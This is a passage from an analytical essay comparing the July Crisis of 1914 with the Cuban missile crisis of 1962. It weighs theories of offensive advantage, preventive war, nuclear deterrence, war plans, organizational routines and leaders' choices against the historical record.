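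In 1962, Van Evera's three conditions give different results for Cuba and for a general war. Kennedy had six days of secrecy, and a surprise air strike could have destroyed many of the missiles before they were ready to fire, after which an invasion could have taken the island. This first-move advantage helps to explain the Joint Chiefs' advice. But an attack on Cuba would have left the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons elsewhere and a large army close to Berlin, so moving first offered much less protection in a war between the superpowers. Khrushchev had opened with a secret deployment that he meant to reveal once it was complete, the kind of fait accompli that Van Evera associates with a strong offence.

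### Whether Germany expected a short war

*The New History of World War I* (Lieber 2007) is the most direct challenge to this account of 1914. Drawing on newer historical research, Lieber argues that German leaders provoked the war to dominate the continent and knew it would almost certainly be long and bloody. He denies that they relied on a bold plan for quick victory, lost control of events or attacked because they feared their enemies would move first. If he is right, the cult of the offensive did not mislead the government that matters most to Van Evera's argument.

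Moltke's views support part of this. His predecessor, Alfred von Schlieffen, was convinced that Germany could beat France in a few weeks and then turn on Russia. According to 1914-1918-online's *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (2021), Moltke came to expect a long war even though he had developed Schlieffen's plan further. The Hamburg Institute for Social Research's *The Ambivalence of Learning* also reports that he considered a short war improbable.

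Moltke could expect a long war and still think it vital to attack early. 1914-1918-online explains that German planners wanted a rapid offensive in the west because they hoped to avoid a two-front war of attrition. Suppose a general thinks that attacking at once gives a 30% chance of a quick victory and that waiting a few days reduces it to 10%. He expects a long war either way, but he still has a strong reason to hurry, especially if he dreads a long war. Lieber's evidence is therefore stronger against the claim that German leaders thought conquest would be easy than against the claim that they thought delay would be dangerous.

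His denial that they feared an enemy's first move is harder to answer. Moltke's message of 30 July seems to contradict it, but German generals had wanted a war for years, and Moltke may have used urgency as an argument for one. The German government also let Russia order general mobilization first, which made it easier to present Germany as the victim. On 1 August the Prussian war ministry was reportedly indignant about the lost day. The civilians had evidently accepted a day's delay for a political advantage, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the fear of being late controlled them.

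Jack Snyder defended the older theory against Lieber in an exchange published as *Correspondence* (2008). Even if Lieber is entirely right about German motives, part of that theory would survive, because three of Van Evera's five steps were Russian and one was French, and evidence about German motives doesn't explain why Russian ministers were in a hurry. *July 1914 revisited and revised* (Williamson 2014) reports that recent research has moved away from blaming Germany alone, and portrays Russia as more assertive, the Franco-Russian alliance as more aggressive and Austria-Hungary as more desperate.

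### Fear of decline

A first-move advantage is a reason to act before the opponent does, perhaps within hours. A preventive motive works over years, as a government compares war now with a possible later war on worse terms. Copeland's *Rethinking Realist Theories of Major War* introduces a book that treats this problem of shifting power as central and has chapters on both July 1914 and the Berlin and Cuban crises.

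Expecting to decline does not by itself make war attractive, as a simple calculation shows. Let victory be worth 1 and defeat 0, with lasting peace worth *v*. If the chance of winning is *a* now and *b* later, and the chance that war will come later anyway is *q*, fighting now is better when

*a* > *qb* + (1 − *q*)*v*.

Suppose a government has a 60% chance of winning a war now and a 40% chance later, and values lasting peace at 0.8, where victory is worth 1 and defeat 0. It should fight now only if it thinks a later war is more than 50% likely. If that chance is 90%, waiting is worth 0.44, compared with 0.60 for fighting now. If it is 20%, waiting is worth 0.72, and the government should keep the peace even though its position is getting worse.

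By 1914 German leaders had reason to expect Germany to decline. Schlieffen had drawn up his plan in 1905, when Russia was too weak after its defeat by Japan to help France. Rearmament by all the great powers soon closed that opportunity, according to the Hamburg Institute for Social Research. Russia was enlarging its army, and France had offered to pay for railways that would carry Russian troops toward the German border faster. Christensen and Snyder estimate that at the end of 1913 Russia's strength relative to Germany's was still two or three years from its peak. Bethmann Hollweg wondered whether to bother planting trees on his estate near Berlin, because he expected the Russians to be there in a few years.

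His remark expresses two beliefs, that Russia would grow stronger and that it would attack. The second had not always been common among German leaders. In 1910 the foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, privately said that nobody would start a war unless Germany did. On that assumption *q* is low and the preventive motive disappears, however fast Russia is growing. One possible reason Germany did not fight in earlier crises, when its military odds were better, is that its leaders were then less convinced that war was coming. The power shift gave them a reason for war only if they also believed that Russia would attack.

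Even a government that fears decline can build up its army, find new allies or seek an agreement with the rising power instead of going to war. Levy and Vasquez point out that domestic politics strongly influences which of these it chooses. Fear of decline is also hard to separate from ambition. Lieber sees the German decision that others attribute to fear as a bid for dominance, and Van Evera accepts that German leaders sometimes used security as a pretext for expansion.

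In 1962 the preventive motive was mainly American. The United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons that could reach its opponent's territory, and Soviet missiles in Cuba would have reduced that lead within weeks. Kennedy could therefore expect attacking to become more dangerous as more of the missiles became operational. The Soviet Union, as the weaker side, had little reason to start a war but had a reason to look for a cheap way to catch up.

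The theory correctly predicts pressure for an early American attack, which Kennedy resisted. Part of the reason may be that an agreement could reverse the decline the United States faced. The Soviet Union could ship the missiles home from Cuba while American aircraft watched, whereas Germany could not ask Russia to undo its economic growth or disband its new regiments. The expected decline was probably also less serious in 1962, because the United States would have kept a large lead in long-range weapons even if the missiles had stayed.

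### Nuclear weapons and the cost of war

Nuclear weapons offer a simpler explanation of the peaceful outcome. They made it plain in advance how destructive a general war would be, and they made retaliation likely even from the losing side. *The Cuban missile crisis* (Hershberg, 2010) puts the possible death toll of a war in 1962 at half a billion. The threat of retaliation can deter even an attacker that expects to win, as long as it believes that some of the other side's weapons would survive and reach its cities.

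This fear weakens each of the pressures already described. A superpower that can destroy any attacker does not depend on an ally for its survival, gains little by striking a day early, and can remain safe while its rival grows stronger. According to *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critical summary in The National Interest, Waltz concluded that an escalation threatening a nuclear opponent's core interests would be too risky to contemplate, and that if it happened anyway, a few warheads would probably end the fighting quickly.

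If Lieber is right that German leaders in 1914 expected a long and bloody war and still chose it, then knowing that a war will be terrible is not enough to prevent it. For nuclear weapons to be the reason the 1962 crisis ended without war, they must have added something more, presumably that no victory could be worth the damage and that the damage would come within hours, before anyone could reconsider.

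Fear of retaliation also deters only people who are deciding whether to fight. It did not stop Khrushchev from sending the missiles or Kennedy from preparing an attack, and it offers little protection against a war that nobody orders. In *The Missiles of 1962*, Katzenstein (2025) treats malfunctions in the American and Soviet military organizations as a possible cause of inadvertent nuclear war during the crisis.

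### One structural theory against another

If nuclear weapons explain the peace of 1962, that peace was a structural outcome, and we can learn little about the quality of Kennedy's or Khrushchev's judgment from the contrast with 1914. In that case, the two crises refute the structural theory that rivalry, alliances and war plans are enough to cause war, but the refutation relies on another structural theory, that these are not enough when each side can destroy the other.

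Nuclear deterrence is also a reason to put the chance of war much lower in 1962 than in 1914, since leaders knew before the crisis what the weapons could do. This reason does not depend on the crisis having ended peacefully. But it may not justify a figure as low as 5%, given how close the superpowers may have come to war.

Comparing the two crises cannot show whether nuclear weapons or the number of great powers made the difference, because the crises cover only two of the four possible combinations of these factors.

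| | No nuclear weapons | Nuclear weapons on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Several great powers | July 1914: war | No case in the pair |
| Two great powers | No case in the pair | October 1962: peace |

Most of the evidence for the stability of a two-power world comes from the Cold War, when both powers had nuclear weapons for all but the first few years. This makes it hard to separate the effect of having two powers from the effect of nuclear weapons. Adding the Berlin crisis of 1961 or the approach of war in 1938–39 does not help, because the first had two leading powers with nuclear weapons, as in October 1962, and the second had several powers without them, as in July 1914. The missing case is one with two leading powers and no nuclear weapons. Athens and Sparta, often described as the two leading powers of Greece, went to war in 431 BC, which suggests that having only two powers does not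 guarantee peace. But ancient Greece differs from the Cold War in too many other ways to be a good comparison.

Waltz offered both explanations. He first attributed the Cold War's stability to its two-power structure. According to an article in E-International Relations, he later came to believe that nuclear weapons virtually rule out war between states that have them, whatever the other material conditions. If that later view is right, the number of powers hardly matters once they have nuclear weapons, and the alliance theory is not needed to explain 1962. *World War I, in Theory* (2014) likewise notes that the nuclear revolution has called into question the central place of 1914 in theories of war.

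The disagreement between Kennedy and the Joint Chiefs counts against a strong nuclear explanation. The Chiefs may have expected American superiority to deter a Soviet reply. If so, the same weapons were a reason to attack for the Chiefs and a reason to wait for Kennedy, and the outcome depended partly on whose view prevailed.

A similar doubt applies to 1914. *What can international relations theory learn* (Lebow, 2014) concludes from recent historical work that leaders tended to exaggerate both the constraints on themselves and the freedom of others to act differently. A minister who says he has no choice may be right, or he may be overlooking choices that a colleague can see.

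## The record on military plans and organizations

A minister who says he has no choice is most likely to be right when his army has prepared for only one kind of war, as the German army had by July 1914. Its general staff had stopped updating its other plan, for a main offensive against Russia, in 1913. After that, any German mobilization would send most of the army west to attack France, whatever quarrel had caused it.

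### The German and Russian plans

Germany's plan to beat France first left little time for diplomacy because it relied on Germany mobilizing faster than Russia, as the historian Marc Trachtenberg explains in his contribution to *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues 2017). If Russia prepared quietly during a crisis, that lead would shrink, and Germany would have to divide its army between two fronts and give up hope of a decisive victory in the west.

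The route to France made the timing even tighter. Schlieffen had meant to cross both Belgium and the southern Netherlands. Moltke wanted the Netherlands to stay neutral so that Germany could keep trading through Dutch ports, so his right wing had to pass through a narrow corridor at Liège, a Belgian city ringed by forts, whose railway lines he needed. He planned to seize it in the first days of mobilization, before the Belgians could fully man its defences, using brigades that would not wait for their reservists. Other armies could mobilize and then wait behind their frontiers while diplomats talked, but the German timetable included an attack on a neutral country within days. The general staff kept the operation so secret that the chancellor appears to have learned of it only at the end of July.

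Russian ministers wanted a smaller mobilization than the general staff had prepared. Sazonov hoped that mobilizing only four military districts would warn Austria-Hungary without threatening Germany. But the general staff had no worked-out plan for this, because it expected to fight both countries at the same time. The Warsaw district bordered both, so including it would alarm Germany, but leaving it out would weaken the front against Austria-Hungary. The districts also shared reservists and trains, so a partial mobilization would disrupt a general one if Russia needed it a few days later. The generals therefore preferred to mobilize fully or not at all.

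The Tsar approved general mobilization on 29 July, but withdrew his approval that evening after a telegram from the Kaiser and allowed only partial mobilization. The generals then persuaded Sazonov to support general mobilization, and he persuaded the Tsar. The technical objection to partial mobilization was real, but it rested on the lack of a plan, which the general staff could have written in any of the previous years.

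Plans were also less fixed than the generals implied. Hamilton and Herwig (2010), in *War Planning 1914*, describe planning as a continuous process in which anxious and poorly informed people sometimes reversed themselves at the last minute or improvised major changes. Russia went to war on a modified version of its Mobilization Schedule 19A. If staffs could alter their plans that late, we should be somewhat suspicious of a general who told his government that nothing could change.

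### The Kaiser and Moltke on 1 August

On the afternoon of 1 August, soon after signing the mobilization order, the Kaiser received a telegram from his ambassador in London that seemed to convey a British promise to keep France neutral if Germany did not attack it. He told Moltke to set aside the German plan and send the whole army east. Moltke refused, saying that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men and that the attempt would produce a disorderly crowd without supplies. The Kaiser replied that Moltke's uncle, the chief of staff who had beaten Austria and France, would have given him a different answer.

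Kaiser Wilhelm and Moltke agreed to let the trains run west as planned and to move troops east afterwards if France stayed neutral. Wilhelm also ordered the division about to enter Luxembourg to halt. Late that night a telegram from King George V showed that the ambassador had misunderstood the British, and Wilhelm told Moltke to go ahead.

This episode is the July Crisis's clearest example of a plan standing in the way of a ruler who wanted to change course, which is the kind of evidence an organizational explanation needs. But it had little effect on the outcome. Germany declared war on Russia that same evening, so Moltke's refusal could affect only how far the war spread, and the British offer turned out not to exist. The Kaiser also held back the advance into Luxembourg for some hours, so he could interrupt the plan even if he could not redirect it. Hermann von Staab, a railway specialist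 of the German general staff, later argued in a book that the army could have turned east.

The German command was also divided before 1 August. On 30 July, Moltke sent a message urging Austria-Hungary to mobilize, the same day that Bethmann Hollweg sent his warning to Vienna. Berchtold is said to have asked who was in charge in Berlin. Moltke had no authority to make foreign policy, and his message undercut the chancellor's only serious attempt to restrain Austria-Hungary. It probably did not change the result, because the ministers in Vienna had shown no sign of stopping, but it gave them a reason to ignore Bethmann Hollweg.

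### Timetables or decisions

The British historian A. J. P. Taylor drew the strongest conclusion from this history, writing that the war was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* describes heads of state who tried to back away at the last moment while military schedules pulled them forward.

Levy (1990), in *Preferences, Constraints, and Choices in July 1914*, took a more moderate position. He asked whether leaders' interests and the limits on their choices explain the war better than their mismanagement of the crisis. He later summarized his answer by saying that war was already likely when the Archduke died, given the structure of power and alliances, what leaders wanted, and each state's domestic problems. Leaders had only a little room to manoeuvre, and it shrank as the crisis went on. On this view, governments had used up most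 of their alternatives by the last days of July, and war plans could then narrow their choices further.

Trachtenberg doubts that military schedules overwhelmed statesmen, because in his view the statesmen knew what they were doing. He starts with the measures the Russian government adopted on 24 and 25 July to speed up a later mobilization. He infers from the secrecy of these measures that Russian leaders knew they might provoke Germany, since the Russians could have taken harmless steps openly. A Russian document of November 1912 had recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to calm an enemy during such preparations. On 29 July Sazonov falsely assured the German ambassador that Russia was taking no steps against Germany. On 30 July the French government advised the Russians to claim that they were slowing their preparations while continuing them.

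German intelligence noticed the Russian measures, and the generals in Berlin knew a good deal about them, as the historian Ulrich Trumpener showed in 1976. In a memorandum of 28 July, Moltke wrote that Germany's military position was getting worse by the day. Trachtenberg concludes that the German generals were mainly reacting to Russia when they demanded mobilization. But here too Moltke may have been using urgency as an argument for war. The historian Paul Kennedy, quoted by Levy and Vasquez, complained that the First World War supplies enough data to support any hypothesis a strategist brings to it.

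Trachtenberg accepts one part of the timetable argument, that Russia's general mobilization cut short a negotiation that might have succeeded. Bethmann Hollweg had changed course in the early hours of 30 July, after he heard of Russia's partial mobilization, and Grey was offering to obtain satisfaction for Austria-Hungary. On 31 July Grey went further and said that Britain would stand aside if France and Russia rejected a reasonable German proposal. But the negotiation existed only because military preparations had made the threat of war credible, and those preparations also convinced the German generals that they could not wait. On this account, removing the military pressure would also have ended the diplomacy, although Trachtenberg thinks that slower Russian preparations and faster British diplomacy might have changed the outcome.

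Two scholars in the same exchange reject Trachtenberg's even-handedness. Dale Copeland argues that the order of the mobilizations is a distraction, because Germany preferred a continental war to a negotiated settlement, while France and Russia mobilized because they believed war was days away. Stephen Schuker holds that in France and Russia the idea of preventive war was largely confined to soldiers, who had little political power. If either is right, the German plan carried out a policy the government already had. This disagreement about motives does not contradict Trachtenberg's point that governments on both sides understood mobilization was dangerous when they ordered it.

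Herwig (2011), in *“Military Doomsday Machine”?*, calls the timetable argument "specious". He and Richard Hamilton brought together eleven scholars to study who decided on war in each country, and they found that a group of about five to ten people made the decision in every case. Generals had demanded war or mobilization before, as Conrad did year after year, and civilians had turned him down each time. In July 1914, according to Herwig, the generals' demands again had no effect until the politicians had decided.

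This finding is strong evidence against the idea that military plans set off the war without anyone deciding to fight, but we learn little from it about which options the decision-makers thought they had. Herwig notes that both the Tsar and the Kaiser rejected war during the crisis before their advisers persuaded them otherwise. In Russia, the advisers succeeded with an argument about mobilization schedules. The ministers made the decision, but the general staff had shaped the options they chose from.

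Poor communication between soldiers and civilians made this worse. Herwig reports that civilian ministers in most capitals kept treaties from their generals. Italy's chief of staff did not know what his country had promised its allies, and in April 1914 he offered Austria-Hungary troops for a war in which Italy then stayed neutral. In Germany, the generals kept the plan to attack Liège from the civilian government. Because the government did not know the army would attack Belgium within days, it could not judge how much time it had.

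Civilians could still overrule soldiers when they cared enough. 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* describes governments that gave up the military advantage of a sudden strike to look like the injured party. Poincaré, by then president of France, kept French troops ten kilometres behind the border so that no accidental clash could make France seem the aggressor. The army obeyed, although the order meant giving up ground it wanted.

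Whether the war was inadvertent and who was to blame for it are separate questions. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes for a course on the causes of war list three versions of the claim that Germany caused the war, and in two of them the war is inadvertent. Jarausch's *The Illusion of Limited War* (1969) describes Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg's acceptance of a possible European war as a calculated risk, taken in the hope of splitting the Entente. If so, he did not stumble into war, though it may not have been the war he wanted. The army's plan determined how long he had to withdraw if the gamble went wrong. He had about a day and a half between warning Vienna and learning of Russia's general mobilization.

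The military plans explain the war's speed and spread better than they explain why governments wanted to fight. Austria-Hungary decided to attack Serbia without pressure from a timetable. But once Russia had mobilized, the German plan turned a Balkan conflict into an attack on France and Belgium. If Germany had been able to mobilize and wait, there would have been several more days to consider Grey's proposals. Whether anyone in Berlin would have used that time depends on whether Copeland is right about what the German government wanted.

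### Allison's organizational-process model

Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971) explains the missile crisis with three models. The rational-actor model treats each government as one person choosing the best means to an end. The governmental-politics model treats decisions as the result of bargaining among officials. The organizational-process model, which matters most here, treats a government as a set of large organizations with their own tasks and standard procedures. Leaders can start these procedures but can rarely invent new ones in a few days. When an order does not match a procedure, the organization tends to do something familiar instead.

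Khrushchev wanted the missiles in Cuba to stay secret until they were ready. But the Soviet crews laid out their sites as they did at home and did little to camouflage them, which helped American analysts recognize the sites from the air. Allison uses this as an example of troops following their construction manual when a rational planner who needed secrecy would have hidden the sites.

Allison's model implies that activities scheduled before a crisis will continue during it, and that units will carry out unusual orders in their usual way. Because he based the model on the Cuban missile crisis, the best test uses facts he did not have in 1971, such as the details of the submarine B-59, which emerged only in the 1990s.

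### The blockade and the submarine B-59

Kennedy wanted the blockade to give Khrushchev time to think, but the navy saw it as a familiar operation with its own rules. In a well-known story, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked Admiral George Anderson how he would stop the first ship, and Anderson told him that the navy had run blockades since the eighteenth century and needed no help. Witnesses later disagreed about what the two men said, so the story is weak evidence of how the navy behaved. In dealing with surface traffic, the navy largely did what Kennedy wanted and let ships through.

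Submarines were harder to handle. According to *Driving Toward Nuclear War* (Glaeser, 2025), McNamara had forbidden the use of live ammunition against Soviet vessels, but American ships could not reach a submerged submarine by radio, so the Americans decided to drop practice depth charges, weaker than real ones, as a signal to surface. They sent the procedure to the Soviet government a few days beforehand, but Glaeser thinks it highly unlikely that the submarine captains ever received it.

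On 27 October American ships forced B-59, a Soviet diesel submarine carrying a nuclear torpedo, to surface. It had been underwater for days, its batteries were nearly empty, and men were fainting in the heat. The captain had strict orders never to let anyone force him to the surface. The Americans had dropped charges as a signal, but the charges damaged the boat and the crew took them for an attack. In Glaeser's account, an American aircraft then fired machine guns near the surfaced submarine, and the captain ordered an emergency dive and told his men to ready the nuclear torpedo. The chief of staff of the submarine group, who happened to be aboard, talked him out of using it.

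Katzenstein gives a different reason for the restraint. He writes that American planes dropped flares, turned on searchlights and fired tracer rounds, and that the noise made it impossible to talk on the bridge. After the captain went below, the officer Vasili Arkhipov stayed briefly on the bridge and read an apologetic signal from one of the American ships. Katzenstein therefore credits new information with stopping the attack, whereas Glaeser credits one officer's persuasion. Glaeser also warns that parts of an eyewitness report about the boat are disputed. Both writers say that the captain ordered the torpedo readied, that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had any part in the decision, and that the Americans did not intend to attack.

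Allison's model explains the B-59 incident well up to the captain's order. American sailors turned an instruction to avoid violence into something close to an ordinary antisubmarine hunt, and the captain reacted as his training and orders had prepared him to. The model is less helpful in explaining why the boat did not fire, because nothing in the routine required Arkhipov to be aboard or to stay on the bridge.

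### The nuclear alert

On 24 October the Strategic Air Command, which controlled most American long-range bombers and missiles, went to DEFCON 2. Its commander, General Thomas Power, sent his crews an uncoded message that Soviet listeners could hear. Some writers interpret the message as an unauthorized threat to Moscow, and others as an ordinary instruction to stay calm and follow procedure.

The alert also put large numbers of armed aircraft in unfamiliar places. The political scientist Scott Sagan searched the archives for what went wrong, and Katzenstein retells several of his cases. On 25 October a sentry at an air base near Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and sounded an alarm that spread across the region. At a base in Wisconsin the wrong bell rang, signaling that nuclear war had begun. Pilots started their engines and headed down the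 runway, and an officer had to drive out to stop them.

Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. A test tape simulating such a launch had been running just as a satellite came over the horizon. The operators had no advance notice of the satellite because the facility that normally gave it had been busy with other warning work.

Sagan used these cases to compare two theories. High reliability theory holds that organizations can run dangerous technology almost without accidents through training, backups and strict discipline. Normal accident theory holds that some accidents are inevitable when a system has many interacting parts and little slack between them, because nobody can foresee every combination of faults. Sagan found evidence for both but favoured normal accident theory, mainly because the organizations resisted learning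 from their own mistakes. However, none of his cases from October 1962 ended in a nuclear explosion, so a supporter of high reliability theory can reply that the backups worked. It is hard to say how many near misses would prove that reply wrong.

### Two U-2 flights

On 27 October an American U-2 was collecting air samples near the North Pole to detect Soviet nuclear tests. The air force had scheduled the mission before the crisis and nobody cancelled it. On its way back to Alaska the plane strayed over Soviet territory. American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles took off to protect it. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that the Soviet Union could have mistaken such a plane for an attacking bomber.

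Glaeser writes that Soviet fighters intercepted the U-2, but in Katzenstein's account they were about to intercept it and held their fire when it corrected its course. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, has speculated that air force officers deliberately left the flight on the schedule to provoke a war. Glaeser reports this only as speculation. A simpler explanation is that, as a matter of routine, a mission unrelated to Cuba stayed on a list that nobody at the White House was reading. Allison's model predicts this kind of behaviour. Kennedy said, "There is always some sonofabitch who doesn't get the word." Glaeser objects that the fault lay with an arrangement that kept producing flights, whoever was in charge of it.

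On the same day, a Soviet missile crew shot down another U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. The commander of Soviet forces on the island had forbidden anyone to fire without his explicit confirmation. According to Glaeser, he was ill, and when his deputies could not reach him, they gave the order to fire themselves. They had trained to expect bombers behind a reconnaissance plane, and after a sleepless night they believed that the Americans were about to invade. Many of Kennedy's advisers assumed that the order had come from the Kremlin and that Khrushchev was withdrawing his offer of the previous evening.

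This incident only partly supports the organizational model. The deputies followed a rehearsed air-defence drill, as the model would predict, but they broke a standing order to do so. The person who could have told them whether the drill or the order took priority was absent, so they had to decide themselves.

### Forces that leave their peacetime footing

Glaeser suggests why so much of this happened within a few days. In peacetime, soldiers follow barracks routine and written regulations, want promotion and the approval of their official superiors, and can communicate reliably with headquarters. When their unit deploys for a possible war, they start to think about survival and getting the job done. They talk more to the officers beside them and less to a distant command, and judge an order partly by whether it seems to work. The unit therefore becomes more independent of the centre just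 when political leaders most want to control it.

Commanders cannot simply forbid subordinates to act without permission, because a force that waits for permission in every case is useless once its communications fail. For the same reason, they must give crews the physical ability to fire nuclear weapons in advance. Soviet submarines had this ability when they left port, as did American bombers when they left their bases. Political leaders kept the formal right to decide whether to fire, but their control depended on the crews obeying.

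Kennedy and Khrushchev could see some of the confusion in their own forces, but Glaeser argues that each mistook the other side's local actions for deliberate moves. Such misreadings increase the danger because one side could answer an accident with a deliberate escalation.

Glaeser's theory explains the shooting down of the U-2 over Cuba well, but it is less successful with the flight near the North Pole, which was a peacetime routine that continued unchanged. His evidence also comes largely from a single day, which he chose because so much went wrong on it. To show that deployment itself loosens control, he would need to compare how often units acted without orders before and after they went on alert. He concedes that independence can also calm a crisis. He adds a story, which no document has confirmed, that an American missile crew on Okinawa received a launch order and its commander refused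 to follow it because it did not match the alert level.

Katzenstein makes that possibility central. In his account, the power to start or stop a nuclear war extended beyond the White House and the Kremlin through many layers of both armed forces, to base commanders, submarine captains and radar operators. Each layer added ways for things to go wrong, but also people who could notice. In 1962 those people mostly held back. Of the incidents described above, Kennedy contained one, the loss of the U-2 over Cuba, by deciding not to bomb the missile site. People much further down the chain of command contained the others, and Kennedy did not know about most of those incidents at the time.

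This is awkward for leadership explanations, because wise leaders could not have guaranteed peace. It also weakens any account that treats organizations only as a source of danger, because the officer on the Wisconsin runway was a safeguard even if the bomber crews were a risk.

### Room to stop, supervision or luck

In both crises, armed forces did things their political leaders had not intended. Moltke urged Austria-Hungary to mobilize while the chancellor was urging it to negotiate, and Soviet officers in Cuba fired without permission while Khrushchev was looking for a settlement. The crises may have ended differently because the plans of 1962 gave leaders more points at which to stop.

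| Step | What it set in motion | Could leaders stop there? |
|---|---|---|
| Russian general mobilization, 1914 | Troops gathered behind the frontier | Yes; the Tsar promised the Kaiser that they would not attack while talks continued |
| German mobilization, 1914 | Attacks on Luxembourg and Liège within days | For a few hours at most |
| Blockade of Cuba, 1962 | Ships waited at sea | Yes |
| DEFCON 2, 1962 | Armed bombers flew or stood ready to take off | Yes, with some risk of accident |
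| Air strikes and invasion of Cuba, planned in 1962 | Days of bombing, then a landing | Doubtful once Soviet troops had come under attack |
| American plan for general nuclear war, 1962 | Thousands of nuclear weapons | Very doubtful |

The first American steps were much easier to halt than German mobilization, but the later ones were not. Glaeser describes a plan for nearly a week of bombing followed by an invasion with more than 90,000 soldiers. American planners knew almost nothing about the roughly one hundred short-range nuclear weapons that Soviet troops had in Cuba. Katzenstein reports that the local commander controlled these weapons for several days at the height of the crisis. Moscow told him on 27 October not to use them without its approval, but his units had the warheads, and the loss of the U-2 that same day showed that local forces might not follow such an instruction.

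The plan for general war was even more rigid. Kennedy and McNamara had asked for one with more options, and the military had resisted. Scholars who have reconstructed the version in force in October 1962 estimate that it called for about 3,500 weapons with a combined power of 6,300 megatons. The average weapon, at 1.8 megatons, was more than a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Glaeser doubts that crews trained for years in all-out attack would have carried out the new, more selective options. The United States therefore also had something like the German plan of 1914, but Kennedy could take several steps before he reached it, while Bethmann Hollweg had almost none available.

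Leaders also had to use those stopping places, and civilian supervision helped them do so. McNamara's ban on live ammunition made an attack on a submarine less likely, although the practice charges were themselves dangerous. Kennedy's refusal to bomb the missile site after the loss of the U-2 allowed another day for diplomacy. But the White House could supervise only what it knew about, which did not include the schedule of flights near the North Pole or the torpedo on B-59. Sagan concluded that Kennedy may have been prudent but lacked "unchallenged final control" over American nuclear weapons. Political leaders also supervised their armies in 1914, when Poincaré held back his troops from the border and the Kaiser stopped a division outside Luxembourg. Unlike Kennedy, who was trying to avoid war, they acted mostly to avoid blame for a war they expected.

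Nobody knows how dangerous the incidents were, so we can't say how much of the peaceful outcome was luck. If there were ten incidents and each independently had a 2% chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. At 5% each it would be about 40%, and at 0.1% only about 1%. The peaceful outcome hardly helps us choose between these figures, because peace was the more likely result under all of them. The incidents were also not independent, because a crew that believes war has begun is more likely to misread the next signal, which makes later incidents more dangerous.

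In 1992 McNamara learned about the short-range nuclear weapons in Cuba and said that an invasion would have led to nuclear war with 99% probability. Katzenstein rightly objects that such a precise number has no basis. But unlike a stray plane or a faulty alarm, an invasion required an order from Kennedy, and by not giving it he avoided the situation in which luck would have mattered most. Close supervision and plans that could be stopped limited the number of dangerous encounters, but chance decided some of those that remained. For example, the Soviet submarine group sent four boats toward Cuba, and its chief of staff could sail on only one of them.

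## The record on leaders and their choices

Kennedy and Khrushchev could not control what happened aboard a submarine, but they decided whether to attack Cuba and whether to withdraw the missiles. The governments of 1914 faced comparable decisions about Serbia. If leaders made the difference, the two crises should differ in what leaders knew, how they used their time, which options they considered and what they offered.

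### Bethmann Hollweg's gamble

Germany took less than a day to promise Austria-Hungary its support. On 5 July the Kaiser met alone with Bethmann Hollweg and the deputy foreign minister in a palace park in Potsdam, while the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, was away on his honeymoon. The Kaiser thought that Vienna should decide for itself how to answer the assassination and that Germany should stand by it. Bethmann Hollweg agreed, and gave the Austro-Hungarian ambassador this assurance the next morning. The Kaiser's military advisers expected Russia to stay out, and the war minister doubted that Austria-Hungary was serious about fighting.

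Over the following days, Bethmann Hollweg explained his reasoning to his assistant, Kurt Riezler, whose diary is Jarausch's main source. He saw three possible results. A short local war would be a diplomatic triumph and might split the Entente. A continental war against Russia and France would be worse, but the general staff promised a good chance of winning it. Only a world war, with Britain on the other side, seemed unacceptably dangerous. He told Riezler that an attack on Serbia could lead to a world war, and called his policy "a leap in the dark".

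The diary is controversial, and Riezler took no notes at the height of the crisis, summarizing events two weeks later. Bethmann Hollweg's later statements don't settle the matter either. In 1918 he conceded that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense", and in 1919 he denied having encouraged Austria-Hungary to attack. In *Inevitability and War*, Nye (2014) holds that the key German leaders were not planning a preventive war. That is compatible with the diary, since Bethmann Hollweg could have accepted the risk of war without planning one.

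The gamble depended on Austria-Hungary striking while Europe was still shocked by the murders, but seventeen days passed between the German promise and the ultimatum. Bethmann Hollweg spent most of them on his country estate. He complained about the delay but did not reconsider the promise, even though one of the conditions for the gamble's success had failed. He had nearly three times as long as Kennedy, who deliberated in secret for six days, so lack of time can't explain why he examined so few alternatives before 23 July.

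### Attempts to stop in the last week of July

On 28 July the Kaiser read Serbia's reply to the ultimatum and decided that a diplomatic victory was enough. He now favoured a "Halt in Belgrade", in which Austria-Hungary would occupy the Serbian capital, just across the border, and then negotiate. Rauchensteiner (2014), in *The First World War*, thinks the Kaiser's motives are impossible to establish. He may have suddenly grasped the risk, begun to fear Britain, or only wanted to look peaceful.

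Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia that afternoon. According to Mental Floss' *WWI Centennial*, the German government had known since the previous day that the declaration was coming and had not asked Vienna to wait. Bethmann Hollweg sent the Kaiser's idea to Vienna only that night. Jarausch describes it as either a peaceful way out or an alibi, because the chancellor also insisted that Russia must bear the blame if the war spread.

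Bethmann Hollweg began to press Vienna hard on the night of 29 July, when British intervention looked more and more likely. That evening he had still been trying to secure British neutrality by promising that Germany would take no French territory in Europe. The next morning Jagow admitted to the British ambassador that the chancellor would not have made the offer if a warning from the German ambassador in London had reached Berlin a few hours earlier. Bethmann Hollweg now faced the one outcome he had thought unacceptable. On 30 July he told the Prussian ministers that "we have lost control", though he still hoped for a favourable answer from Vienna.

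Berchtold refused to compromise. The Austrian emperor, Franz Joseph, replied that mediation came too late, since his troops were already marching and Russia had mobilized. Berchtold also had less to gain from a halt than the Germans did. In Nye's account, Austria-Hungary was fighting to weaken Serbia before it became a magnet for the empire's own Slavs, and occupying Belgrade for a few weeks would not have achieved that. Bethmann Hollweg did not withdraw his promise, either. Even his sharpest message to Vienna began by affirming that Germany would fulfil its duties as an ally. Berchtold could reasonably conclude that Germany would fight beside him whatever he did.

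The Tsar hesitated and withdrew the order for general mobilization on 29 July, which showed that one person could delay it. But he had no concession from Vienna to set against his advisers' argument about schedules, and he gave way the next day. If Berchtold had accepted a halt on 29 July, the Tsar would have had a reason to hold out longer.

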